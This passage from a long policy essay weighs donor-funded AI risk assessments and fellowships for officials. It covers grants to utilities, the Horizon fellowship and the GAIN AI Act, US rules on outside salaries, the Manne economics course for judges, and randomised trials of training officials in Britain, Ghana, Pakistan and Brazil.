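The energy audits support this approach. Anderson and Newell found that changing a project's upfront cost by a given percentage affected adoption about 40% more than changing its yearly savings by the same percentage. The audit programme later added grants of this kind, and the Industrial Assessment Centers advertise grants covering up to half the cost of recommended work, up to $300,000 per manufacturer. The Federation of American Scientists goes further in its proposal for states, where it wants each grant to produce a working AI application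 whose risks the state has already reduced, "rather than a report that identifies issues in the abstract".

Grants for fixes have their own problems. A utility that would have paid for a $10,000 fix itself, once it knew of the danger, will still accept $5,000 towards it. Without an assessment, it may also spend the money on the wrong thing. The Massachusetts Clean Water Trust reduces that risk by offering up to $50,000 only to water systems that have completed a cyber security assessment in the past two years. Fixes also cost more than reports, so the money runs out sooner. The New Hampshire Department of Environmental Services awarded about $1.7 million to 29 projects that carried out assessors' recommendations, and then had nothing left. The grants database Granted AI lists the federal scheme for manufacturers as on hold.

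A donor with a fixed budget must therefore choose between many reports and fewer completed repairs. A sensible compromise is to pay for the shared product study first and keep the repair money for fixes the utilities have declined to fund. If the operator lacks time to make the repairs, the grant should cover a contractor's labour as well as equipment.

### Poor advice and the donor's choice of risks

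Free advice can be bad, and a utility that needs help judging an AI product is unlikely to be much better at judging an assessor. Donor funding at least avoids the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and pay their own assessors. Moore gives the example of a British card terminal that passed an evaluation for tamper resistance under the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Researchers then used a paper clip to intercept customers' PINs.

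An honest assessor can still be too optimistic. Anderson and Newell cite earlier studies in which energy-saving programmes run by power and gas companies typically achieved 50% to 80% of the predicted savings. At the lower end of that range, the hypothetical fix would avoid $30,000 of losses instead of $60,000. Society would still gain a net $8,000 after paying for the assessment, but the utility would have spent $10,000 to save itself $9,000 and might reasonably distrust the next free report.

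Donors can tell whether their assessors are good only if they follow up. The energy programme rarely did. Anderson and Newell found usable figures on actual costs and benefits for only 210 of its nearly 40,000 recommendations. They also found that plant staff usually estimated project costs better than the students did. An AI risk assessor could therefore estimate the risk and let the operator estimate the cost of reducing it.

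Quality matters even more when 50 utilities rely on one study, because any mistake in it could affect them all. Having a second expert review the product study might cost $5,000, or $100 per utility, which is a small price for reducing that risk.

Donors also influence which risks an assessor looks for. A donor who worries mainly about cyberattacks might pay for a thorough study of the vendor's remote connection, while the operator is more concerned about the spring floods. The utility may then spend its few spare hours on the donor's priority. The Federation of American Scientists wants the federal government to set the agenda because, it says, states and cities have inconsistent priorities. That would make assessments easier to compare, but it would give the plant's operator even less say in what they cover.

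New York leaves more of the choice to the recipients. Its cyber security grants go to local governments, which have proposed projects ranging from assessments and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) to new firewalls. But a small town then has to choose its own assessor, with little idea of which ones are competent. A donor could give the utility the money and a list of assessors vetted by an independent engineer, and let the operator name the risks to examine first. The assessor should list the risks that nobody examined, so that the manager does not mistake a clean report on cyber security for proof that the tool can cope with a flood.

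## The objection that donors gain influence over policy

Critics of the Horizon Fellowship say that donors already influence national law by paying for advisers in senators' offices, and that voters have no say in it. A donor who decides which risks an engineer examines at a water plant has some influence over one town's repairs, but paying for a senator's adviser could extend that influence to national law.

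### Influence without instructions

There is little evidence for the crudest version of the objection, that donors tell officials what to write. The more serious version does not depend on that claim.

Suppose a foundation that believes advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe pays a non-profit to place AI specialists in government. People who share the foundation's worry are the most likely to apply. A senator's office takes one of them because nobody on its staff understands the technology. The senator asks the specialist which bills deserve attention, which witnesses to call and whether a company's objections are sound. The specialist answers honestly, but the answers may reflect one side of a dispute, and the staff cannot tell which parts other experts would reject. The specialist may also hope to work next at an institute that the same foundation supports, and so have a reason not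 to offend it. Voters cannot remove the foundation as they can the senator, and they may never learn that it was involved.

The danger is greater if nobody in the office can check the advice. Irwin (2026) reports in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* that in October no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting what looked like the first such aide. Moran told Irwin that in every other office, the person who handles AI also handles other subjects. A specialist provided free of charge to an office like that will probably have more influence than one who joins a team of ten.

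### Horizon and the GAIN AI Act

In November 2023, during Horizon's first year as an independent organisation, The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Zwetsloot whether Open Philanthropy's concern with long-term risks biased the fellows against dealing with present harms, and whether fellows from large AI companies gave those companies undue influence. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon neither takes nor teaches policy positions, and that some former employees of the companies are quite critical of them because of what they saw there. Fellows' work at the time included auditing AI tools for equity, a present concern.

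The most specific case since then involves Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana whose office hosted a Horizon fellow. While the fellow was there, Banks's office worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office then drafted the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced AI chips. Banks introduced it in August 2025, and legislators later added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Washington Examiner points out that many people in effective altruism, the charitable movement with which Dustin Moskovitz identifies, support limits on chip sales to China.

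Nobody has shown that the fellow shaped the bill. The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office, which did not respond. The order of events does not prove influence, because national security hawks favour export controls for their own reasons, and a senator already worried about China might both host a technology fellow and write a chip bill.

Some congressional offices that host a fellow will introduce AI bills they would have introduced anyway. Horizon has placed fifteen fellows in congressional offices, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats. If one in five of the offices that want such a fellow would introduce an AI bill anyway, three of the fifteen would do so without the fellow's influence. To show that fellows influenced the bills, critics would have to compare the host offices with similar offices that had no fellow, or find drafts that show what the fellow added.

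Horizon's own profiles of its fellows show that some worked on export controls. One fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both then received offers to stay in government. But these offices deal with export controls regardless of who pays their staff, so the profiles do not show that policy changed.

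Tim Stretton, who directs work on congressional oversight at a watchdog called the Project on Government Oversight, argues that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest, because doing so is a conflict of interest. He describes the fellowships as the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress, which is not quite accurate, since Horizon says it takes no corporate money.

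However, Moskovitz, the man behind Horizon's first donor, did have a financial stake in AI. He was a major investor in the $124 million funding round that the AI developer Anthropic held in early 2021. Anthropic needs large numbers of advanced chips, so a law that put American buyers first could well have helped it. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stands to gain personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

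A conflict of interest can exist even if nobody acts on it, which is why a judge steps aside from a relative's case without proof of bias. By that standard, Stretton has a point. But the standard is demanding for AI policy, because a donor with broad views on AI has some interest in almost every bill on the subject, and a fellow who avoided all of those bills would have little work to do.

Horizon's main reply is that host offices direct the fellows' work, as the terms reproduced by Binghamton University confirm. This is a good answer to the fear that Horizon gives orders, but a weaker one to the concern that hosts cannot check the advice they receive, because an office may be able to assign a memo on chip exports without being able to judge it.

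Horizon also says it does not screen applicants for ideology and has donors and fellows from across the political spectrum. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that the fellows disagree about export controls and about effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. The essays are good evidence that Horizon tolerates dissent, but an office with one fellow still gets only one fellow's opinion, even if the cohort's views vary.

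### Money from Google.org and OpenAI

Corporate funding creates a more direct conflict of interest. Google and OpenAI sell AI, and the officials whose training they pay for may later have to buy, review or regulate it. Horizon says it has no position on AI policy, a claim neither company could plausibly make.

A company could influence officials by choosing what a course covers. Even if everything in it is accurate, a course that spends an hour on writing prompts and five minutes on turning down a vendor will leave officials better prepared to use AI than to refuse it. Most registrations for Apolitical's online events were for sessions on using AI, but that may reflect what officials want to learn rather than what Google wants to teach them. A fairer test would be to have purchasing officers take the course and then review a flawed product. If they spotted fewer faults in a Google product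 than in a similar one from a rival, the funder's interest would be a likely explanation.

The bigger danger with OpenAI's grant to oversight bodies is dependence. A body might build its reviews around OpenAI's tools during the free year. When the credits ran out, it would have to start paying or retrain its staff, and it might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed its supplier. OpenAI's promise that reviewers will keep control of their findings addresses interference in a particular review, but it doesn't make it easier to switch suppliers. The body could protect itself by running some of its reviews on another company's model from the start.

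### The law on outside salaries

American law treats outside pay differently in the executive branch and in Congress, and press accounts tend to mix up the rules. For example, the Washington Examiner writes that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress, but the statute does not list the offices of senators or representatives.

Section 209 of the federal criminal code prohibits executive branch employees from taking pay for their official duties from anyone except the United States, as the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 209* (2004) explains. Providing the money is also an offence, according to the text in OpenJurist's *18 USC 209*. A foundation therefore could not add $50,000 to the salary of a specialist at CAISI to match an offer from an AI company. The exceptions include pensions and other benefits from a former employer,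 according to PolicyRisk's *Salary of Government Officials and Employees Payable Only by United States*.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, part of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, an agency can borrow a specialist who remains an employee of an outside organisation. The lender may be, for example, a university or a non-profit whose main functions include providing advice, research or education to governments. Ordinary companies do not qualify, so OpenAI could not use the Act to lend an agency one of its engineers. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more.

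Taken together, the rules are a little odd because they bar a foundation from topping up an official's salary but let a non-profit use the foundation's money to pay the whole salary of a specialist on loan to the same office.

However, when an outside employer pays a government official's salary, the money does not always come from a donor. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on chip exports, came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits and that the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his work in the White House, although Open Philanthropy had supported the centre where he developed his expertise.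 Buchanan says that he followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

In Congress, the Act covers supporting bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. Fellows in the offices of senators and representatives come under their chamber's ethics rules instead, and section 209 does not apply to them. Under Senate Rule 41, anyone not on the government's payroll who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The fellow's supervisor must also tell the ethics committee who pays the fellow.

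Under House ethics guidance, a fellow's duties should not benefit the sponsoring organisation, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. This could keep fellows from working on much of AI policy if "benefit" includes progress towards a policy that the sponsor's donors want. If it means only money or services, the guidance barely addresses the critics' complaint.

### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

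Similar complaints predate Horizon. In March 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was using the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to fund the placement of his associates in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That December it reported that Schmidt had helped fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Ted Cruz cited both articles in a July 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

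Cruz was objecting to the science office's work on algorithmic discrimination, the kind of present harm that Open Philanthropy's critics accuse it of neglecting. In the same letter, he also complained about fellows funded by Moskovitz. People can object to donor influence whatever they think about AI risk, because different donors favour different policies.

Cruz sent similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Commerce and the Department of Transportation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*. He noticed that agencies reported finishing every action due within 180 days of the 2023 executive order on AI, yet had hired only 150 people into AI roles. He asked whether borrowed staff had done the work, and requested their names, duties and assignment agreements.

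The numbers are weak evidence of outside influence. Existing employees could have done much of the work. Borrowing experts is also routine at the National Science Foundation, which had asked for money to help support 1,630 such positions. Cruz also concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy from the inside, but Schmidt had left Google and a philanthropist funded the fellows.

Cruz's complaint about secrecy was better supported. Citing a 2022 Government Accountability Office report, he pointed out that agencies did not have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management. Without a central list, outsiders cannot easily count the donor-funded specialists in government, let alone compare their offices' work with that of other offices.

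### The Manne course for federal judges

The cases of Banks, Buchanan and Schmidt show who paid, but not whether the money changed a decision. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) provides better evidence. It studies the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a privately funded course that trained almost half of all American federal judges between 1976 and 1999.

The legal scholar Henry Manne founded the course to teach judges to analyse law with economics. They learned, for example, that a precaution is worth requiring only if it costs less than the probability of a loss times the size of that loss. The course lasted two or three weeks, with classes six days a week, sometimes from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. Judges appointed by both parties attended, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal who later joined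 the Supreme Court, praised the teaching.

Much of the money came from businesses and conservative foundations. Manne recalled asking eleven large corporations for $10,000 each and relating the request "heavily to antitrust". Ten paid within a few weeks and the eleventh soon after. By 1980 the centre that ran the course had 105 corporate contributors, including Exxon, Ford and Pfizer, according to a Washington Post report described in The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative*. Such companies often had cases before federal judges. Most of the judges the Post quoted said they had not known about the sponsors and that the sponsorship would not affect their decisions.

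Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course. Comparing judges who attended with judges who did not would have been misleading, because the two groups already differed. To estimate what would have happened without the course, they used judges on the same court who attended at other times. In an invented example, Judge A votes against government agencies in 40% of cases before attending and 60% afterwards. Over the same years, Judge B, who has not yet attended, goes from 40% to 45%. The estimated effect is Judge A's 20-point rise minus Judge B's 5-point rise, or 15 points.

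The full calculation does this for all the judges at once:

Y = judge + court-year + γZ + error

Here Y is a decision, such as a vote against an agency, and Z is 1 if the judge has already attended the course and 0 otherwise. The judge term controls for each judge's lasting habits, the court-year term controls for whatever affected the whole court that year, and γ is the estimated effect of the course.

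Chance probably had a lot to do with when a judge attended. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied. Courts also assign most cases at random, so judges were unlikely to get systematically different cases after the course. The data include about 200,000 appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and just over a million sentencing decisions by trial judges from 1992 to 2003.

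The main estimates are in this table. (The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.)

| Decision | Estimated change after the course | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Vote against a labour or environmental agency, within six years | Up 16 percentage points | 3 to 29 |
| Vote against a labour or environmental agency, all years | Up 17 points | 8 to 27 |
| Conservative vote in an economic case, within six years | Up 30 points | 5 to 56 |
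| Conservative vote in an economic case, all years | Up 5 points | −9 to 19 |
| Prison sentence | Up 6 points | 1 to 12 |
| Length of sentence | Up 20% | 0% to 43% |

The result on agencies is the most relevant to AI regulation. It is large even at the low end of the range. It also fits what the course taught, since law-and-economics scholars of the time often criticised labour and environmental rules. The judges used more economic language in their opinions soon after attending, which suggests they had absorbed the ideas.

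The rise in prison sentences is more surprising, because criminal law was not a major part of the curriculum. Judges may have taken the general idea that higher penalties deter people and applied it themselves. Ash and colleagues estimated a smaller effect for drug crimes (5 points) than for other crimes (8 points), but both estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. Their explanation, that lecturers such as Milton Friedman argued for legalising drugs, is therefore unproven.

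### How far to trust the judges study

Some judges may have been changing their minds before they attended. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, votes on agencies show a statistically significant trend in the three years before the course. If judges signed up because they were already turning against regulation, the analysis would attribute to the course a change that had begun without it. The trend disappears in some other versions while the effect remains, which is reassuring, but Ash and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out this explanation.

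The results on agencies also depend on weighting every judge equally in each year. They do not hold if every case counts equally, which gives more weight to busy courts and periods. Some judges also went on to advanced courses, and the organisers kept sending them material and invitations, so the estimates may include the effect of years of contact as well as the first two or three weeks.

Earlier versions of the study produced different numbers. The 2018 draft that The Intercept reported estimated the effect on votes against agencies at about 5 points, and attributed 28% to 42% of the rise in judicial conservatism to the course. The 2024 manuscript estimates the effect on votes against agencies at 16 points, but attributes only 10% of the rise to the course. To get the 10%, Ash and colleagues multiply a 5-point change in conservative votes by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2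 points of the 20-point rise. As the table shows, the 5-point change could easily be zero, so the 10% is little more than an illustration. The draft also found that trained judges influenced their colleagues' language, but the later manuscript finds little evidence of this.

The study also did not test the effect of private funding. It compared judges who had taken the course with judges who had not yet taken it, and there was no similar publicly funded course. If a state university had taught the same economics, the judges might have changed their votes just as much. The donors bought the decision to teach economics, and this version of it, to so many judges.

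The change was not necessarily bad, since a judge who rules against an agency more often may be correcting its mistakes. Ash and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright, who found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. A privately funded course can therefore both improve officials' reasoning and move their decisions towards its donors' preferences.

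### What carries over to AI courses

The judges study makes it harder to dismiss donor-funded teaching as harmless. Federal judges have jobs for life and long experience of hearing one-sided arguments, yet a short course seems to have changed their votes. Ash and colleagues suggest that the course persuaded them because respected scholars taught a general method, and that judges would have seen through obvious propaganda. AI risk assessment is also a general method. A teacher could explain it correctly using only examples of runaway AI systems, or only examples of companies that lost money through excessive caution, and the choice would probably affect the students' priorities.

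A varied list of speakers is not enough to prevent this. Manne invited liberal economists such as Paul Samuelson, but Samuelson usually lectured on personal investments, while conservatives taught many of the subjects closest to the judges' work. Horizon's training covers policy debates about AI and biosecurity, according to Opportunity Desk, a website that lists fellowships. To judge its balance, one would want to know who presents each side and how much time they get.

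The effect on sentencing suggests that a course can affect decisions it wasn't meant to influence. An official who has studied catastrophic AI risk might become too strict about a harmless scheduling tool, while one who has heard mostly about productivity might be too relaxed about a water utility's dosing tool. An evaluator should therefore look at a range of decisions, including some the course didn't cover.

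The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. A few hours of Apolitical's online material can hardly match two or three weeks of full-time study with famous economists. Horizon's ten weeks of part-time training come closer, but its fellows mostly advise decision-makers, whereas the judges made decisions themselves. A judge on an appeals panel has one vote in three, while a civil servant's opinion may need approval from a manager, a lawyer and a minister before it affects a rule.

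Judges also decide many similar cases, so they can apply what they have learned repeatedly and researchers have plenty of data. Few officials make hundreds of recorded decisions about AI. Randomised trials of training for other officials provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, but they don't test what happens when donors have a stake in the result.

### Safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. A House Ethics Committee filing includes the agenda of a three-day AI seminar that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held for senior congressional staff in April 2025. Year-long placements should be at least as public. A public register could list each fellow's host, salary and original donors, and the main bills or rules the fellow worked on. Journalists could then check whether offices hosting one donor's fellows behaved differently from other offices.

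Such a register would work only if Horizon named the people behind its donor-advised funds. Even then, disclosure would mainly help outsiders. The judges in the Washington Post's report thought that knowing about the sponsors would make no difference to them, and a senator's aide may feel the same about a helpful fellow's funders.

Recusal, in which an official steps aside from a matter, works best for narrow financial conflicts. Section 208 of the criminal code generally bars executive branch officials, including borrowed specialists, from particular matters in which they or their employer have a financial interest. A specialist borrowed from a non-profit could not help award that non-profit a contract. But Horizon has no obvious financial interest in chip exports, and the law does not treat a donor's opinion as a financial interest. An office could also keep fellows off any bill their donors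 had publicly supported, but it might then lose its only AI specialist when it needed one.

Hosts have some protection because they choose their own fellows and can turn down a candidate whose views they distrust. Horizon has placed people with both parties, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has recruited fellows too. But hosts choose from candidates whom Horizon has already selected. If nine of ten candidates shared the same view of AI risk, an office that picked at random would usually get someone with that view. Horizon could publish anonymous survey results on its fellows' opinions so that hosts would know which views were common in the pool.

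Pooling money from many donors makes it harder for any one of them to threaten to withdraw, but it does little for balance if they all want the same thing. The centre behind the judges' course had 105 corporate contributors, most of which presumably preferred lighter regulation. Having so many sponsors also made recusal hardly practical, because the companies were almost always before a federal judge somewhere.

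Donors with opposed views would offer better protection if they also had some say over the teaching. Horizon's early supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation as well as Open Philanthropy, but having more donors does not by itself show that they disagree about AI. The protection would be stronger if donors on different sides shared the cost of a course and each side chose half the speakers on disputed questions. An office that hosts a single fellow can get some of the same benefit by spending an hour or so on a call with a known critic before it acts on the fellow's advice.

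Agencies with money to spare can also take over the fellow's salary, as the White House did for Buchanan. They would reimburse the non-profit, and donors would pay only for recruitment and training. Donors would still influence who was available, but the agency would have a reason to ask each year whether the advice was worth the price.

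## Whether training changes what officials decide

The study of American judges had to rely on chance differences in when each judge attended the course. A randomised trial gives firmer evidence because a lottery decides who gets the training, so the two groups differ only by chance at the start. Researchers have run such trials with civil servants in Britain, Ghana and Pakistan, police officers in Ghana and mayors in Brazil.

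The courses taught subjects such as policy evaluation, statistics and tax collection, not AI risk assessment, but they show how far a short course can go towards changing what officials decide. Some trials measured only what officials felt or knew afterwards, while others followed their decisions for a year or more.

### Confidence and knowledge at Britain's Evaluation Academy

The Evaluation Academy is a British government course for civil servants who already study whether policies work. In five days over two weeks, it prepares them to teach the subject to colleagues. The July 2025 course had 63 places for 118 people, so the Evaluation Task Force, the unit that runs it, drew lots within each department and asked the other 55 to wait until November. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) gives these results for the 114 people who completed the final survey:

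| Measure | Average before | Effect of a place | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in teaching evaluation, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | Up 0.84 | 0.60 to 1.08 |
| People across government they would ask for advice | 7.4 | Up 8.0 | 2.2 to 14.0 |
| Score on 27 knowledge questions | 66% | Up 3 points | −1 to 7 |

The gain in confidence was large, though the task force's summary rounds it up to about one point. The gain in knowledge was less than one extra correct answer out of 27, and could easily be due to chance. Participants had about two years of evaluation experience, so they had less to learn than beginners would.

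The way the task force ran the survey may also have affected the results. People on the course answered in silence with an invigilator in the room, while those on the waiting list answered online in their own time and could have looked up the answers, which could have hidden a real gain in knowledge. The gain in confidence could have been inflated because people on the course rated themselves in the final session, when they had just enjoyed it.

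The trial had a control group and found a clear rise in confidence but no clear rise in knowledge. This is another reason to be wary of Apolitical's confidence survey.

The larger networks may matter more for AI. A purchasing officer who cannot interpret a vendor's error rates could at least call someone who can. But the task force did not check whether participants used their new contacts or taught their colleagues well. Long-term effects will also be hard to study by comparing the two groups, because the waiting group was due to take the same course four months later.

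A trial with Pakistani judges had slightly better results for knowledge. Kayani (2026) reports that a short course in economics improved judges' reasoning on test questions "in at least one of the estimated models". This is weak evidence, because a researcher who tries several statistical models will sometimes get a positive result by chance.

### New ideas in Ghana's civil service

In *Can training improve organisational culture*, Azulai, Rasul and colleagues tested a course that encouraged mid-level civil servants in Ghana to suggest improvements. The civil service made the course part of its standard training for a year. Some officials took it individually, and others took it with the rest of their unit. Culture and performance at work had improved 6 to 18 months later, but only among those who took it individually.

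*Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies* (Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why training individuals worked better than training whole divisions, even though colleagues who learn together can support one another afterwards. The course taught officials to break a problem into small parts and propose simple solutions. Officials trained individually did this, and became more likely to raise ideas with colleagues. Divisions trained together fell back on their usual hierarchy and wrote plans for expensive reforms of the entire civil service, which they had no power to carry out.

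Junior staff in Ghana already had ideas before the course. *Innovation, voice, and hierarchy in the public sector*, which draws on 744 of the officials' plans and 51 interviews, finds that supervisors' hostility to new ideas was by far the biggest obstacle to raising them.

The same problem could easily arise with AI. An analyst who learns to recognise a weak safety test still has to report it to a manager, who may already have promised the minister that the system will be running by spring. If the Ghanaian result carries over, training the manager alongside the analyst might not help. The result may not apply to less hierarchical offices, and it certainly does not apply to a utility with three employees.

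Fornasari and colleagues also found that individual training eventually improved administrative processes and public services. These effects come later in the results chain than gains in confidence, but an office can run more smoothly and still approve products it should reject.

### A staged decision in Pakistan

The best-known trial of whether training changes policy choices took place at an elite academy in Pakistan. The participants held the title of deputy minister but had only just joined the civil service. About 200 of the 15,000 people who sit the entrance exam each year pass, and almost all of one year's intake took part.

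In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) used a lottery to give each official either *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to the statistics of cause and effect, or *Mindsight*, a self-help book. Both groups wrote essays, watched lectures by their book's author and discussed how to apply its ideas to their work. The best essays won prizes, and the workshop counted for 5% of the officials' graduation requirements. Because both groups received the same attention and incentives, any later difference between them should come from what they studied.

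Months later, the officials chose between two school policies that the government was considering, deworming pupils and building computer labs. They then read a summary of a randomised trial, in which deworming raised pupils' later incomes by an estimated 13%, and chose again. Among officials who had studied statistics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The self-help group did not move towards deworming, and some of its members changed their beliefs in the opposite direction to the evidence.

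The officials were probably not just trying to please the researchers. Before the choice, the researchers told everyone that computing was important for the 21st-century economy, which should have pushed them towards the labs. The only officials who switched were those who had expected an effect smaller than 13%, so the trial showed them that deworming worked better than they had thought.

The course also changed which evidence officials wanted. The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics* reports that officials became willing to spend about $5,000 of public money on a randomised trial, and Mehmood and colleagues put the increase at 300%. The amount they would spend on a study showing only a correlation fell by half.

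That second change would both help and harm AI risk assessment, where randomised trials are scarce. Someone assessing an advanced model has to work with test results, incident reports and expert estimates, such as Righetti's estimate of deaths from biological attacks. An official who has learned to distrust all evidence except trials might ignore a serious warning. A course for AI assessors would have to teach them how much weight to give each kind of imperfect evidence.

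### Real budgets, and a missing second trial

Officials face no consequences if a choice they make in an experiment turns out badly, so Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) looked at what the same officials did in their jobs a year after the training. In their budget recommendations, those who had studied statistics were twice as likely to support policies backed by trial evidence, and they recommended three times as much money for them. Their support for other policies did not change.

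If this result is right, it is among the strongest evidence that a course can change government decisions. But it may show only that the officials remembered one persuasive study, not that they had become better at judging evidence in general. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) list three policies in their entry in a public trial registry: deworming, school renovations and orphanage renovations. Deworming was the only one with trial evidence, and it was also the policy the officials had read about in the experiment.

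The team also registered the trial late, in December 2022, after Mehmood (2022) had announced the doubling and tripling in a conference abstract that June. Researchers register trials in advance so that they cannot choose the most flattering outcome after seeing the data.

The team designed a second trial to address some of these doubts. It assigned 230 tax officers to the statistics course or a placebo course. Half of the officers then received a summary of a randomised trial showing that reminder letters increase tax payments, and the other half received a study showing only a correlation. The researchers planned to count the letters each officer sent and the tax each one collected. If the course works, it should make officers respond more to the stronger study.

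By January 2023, the researchers had collected the data but not analysed them, and the registry entry contains no results. In June 2026, Mehmood's website listed neither the tax trial nor the original statistics paper among his publications or selected work in progress. The delay could have many innocent reasons, but disappointing results are also less likely to be published. Until the tax results appear, the first trial is best treated as promising but unconfirmed.

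### Forty-five minutes with Brazilian mayors

The clearest evidence that training changes decisions comes from a much shorter session. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities at its convention for mayors. They invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. The speaker described the letters, explained what several trials had found and gave each mayor a printed summary.

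Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. The researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later, typically in the finance department, about whether their municipality was sending the letters. In the group without invitations, 32% of municipalities were sending them. Attending the talk raised that share by 10 percentage points.

J-PAL's *Measuring the impact of information on mayors' policy decisions* reports that an invitation had a smaller effect, of 4 points. If invitations made no difference to mayors who stayed away, the effect on the 38% who attended was roughly 10 points (4 divided by 0.38). The 4-point estimate is the relevant one for a donor paying for invitations, while the 10-point estimate is more useful for judging the talk itself.

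About 330 mayors attended, so the talk changed policy in about 33 municipalities, or one for every ten mayors. The earlier comparison between online courses and Horizon fellows assumed one better decision per 10,000 learners, or even one per 100,000. The Brazilian result suggests that the rate can be far higher when learners have the power to decide and are taught about one specific action.

Mayors could also adopt the letters without a new law or a large budget, and a third of municipalities already had them. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would change harder and more expensive policies. They also point out that mayors might have followed a recommendation from the same trusted organisation without hearing any evidence. If so, a donor could persuade them to adopt a bad policy just as easily.

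The closest equivalent for AI would be a short briefing that asks purchasing officers to do one thing, such as refusing to sign until a vendor supplies its false alarm rate. That could work even if a general course on AI did not. Deciding whether to restrict an advanced model is different, because either choice has serious downsides and a well-funded company is arguing against the official.

A separate experiment by the same researchers tested how 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, weigh evidence from studies of programmes for young children. On average, the officials gave up about $36 of an experimental budget to see a study's results, and they paid more attention to larger studies. But a study from the United States influenced them as much as one from a country closer to Brazil's income level, and about a quarter of the officials did not change their beliefs.

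Ignoring where a study took place could do harm when officials assess AI. For example, a water plant manager might accept a dosing tool's test results from a plant on a cleaner river. A course could teach officials to check for such differences in a few minutes.

### How long the effect lasts

A trial with traffic police in Ghana found that a change in attitudes can last longer than the change in behaviour it is supposed to produce. In *Proud to Belong*, Harris, Borcan and colleagues (2025) studied a two-day course on ethics and professional pride. They chose 21 of 32 police districts in the Accra region at random and trained about half the traffic officers in those districts.

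Twenty months later, officers in the chosen districts had better attitudes towards citizens. They also cheated less in a game in which they tossed a coin in private and earned money for each tail they reported. Enforcement on the road increased more briefly, with officers filing more cases and courts imposing more fines mainly in the first three months. The researchers could use enforcement figures from only 17 of the districts.

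Harris and colleagues suggest three explanations. The trained officers' group chats were busiest in the first three months, so the reminders may have worn off. Superiors may have resented the new behaviour, and lower-ranking officers in the chosen districts were less likely to be promoted. Drivers may also have started obeying the law, which would leave fewer cases to file.

Brazil's reminder letters lasted longer, perhaps because a municipality that has set up a mailing can repeat it without much thought, while a police officer has to decide again at every roadblock. AI assessments involve both kinds of decision. If a course persuades an agency to add a switch-off clause to its standard contract, the clause will probably remain after officials have forgotten the course. But if the course only persuades officials to read test results more carefully, the effect may fade within months unless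 someone reminds them.

### From better regulation to less harm

Even if training changes what officials do, it may not reduce harm. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which involved no training, measured whether harm fell when an understaffed regulator gained the means to do more of its work.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment run with the state's pollution regulator at 960 industrial plants from 2009 to 2011. The experiment supplied enough resources to inspect a randomly chosen half of the plants as often as the rules required. A lottery, rather than the regulator, decided which of these plants received the extra visits. In the comparison group, 44% of plants were inspected less than once a year, although many were breaking the pollution limits.

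Inspections more than doubled, as did plants' chance of being cited for breaking pollution limits. But in an independent survey of the plants' pollution, the share within the limits rose by only 4 percentage points, which could plausibly be due to chance, and average pollution did not fall significantly. The extra inspectors mostly caught plants that were slightly over the limit. They did not catch more extreme polluters, and the regulator did not impose more of the costly penalties that plants feared.

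The regulator had been fairly good at choosing which plants to inspect. In the published version, Duflo and colleagues (2018) estimate that the inspections it chose reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of inspections assigned at random. When it chose, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ten times.

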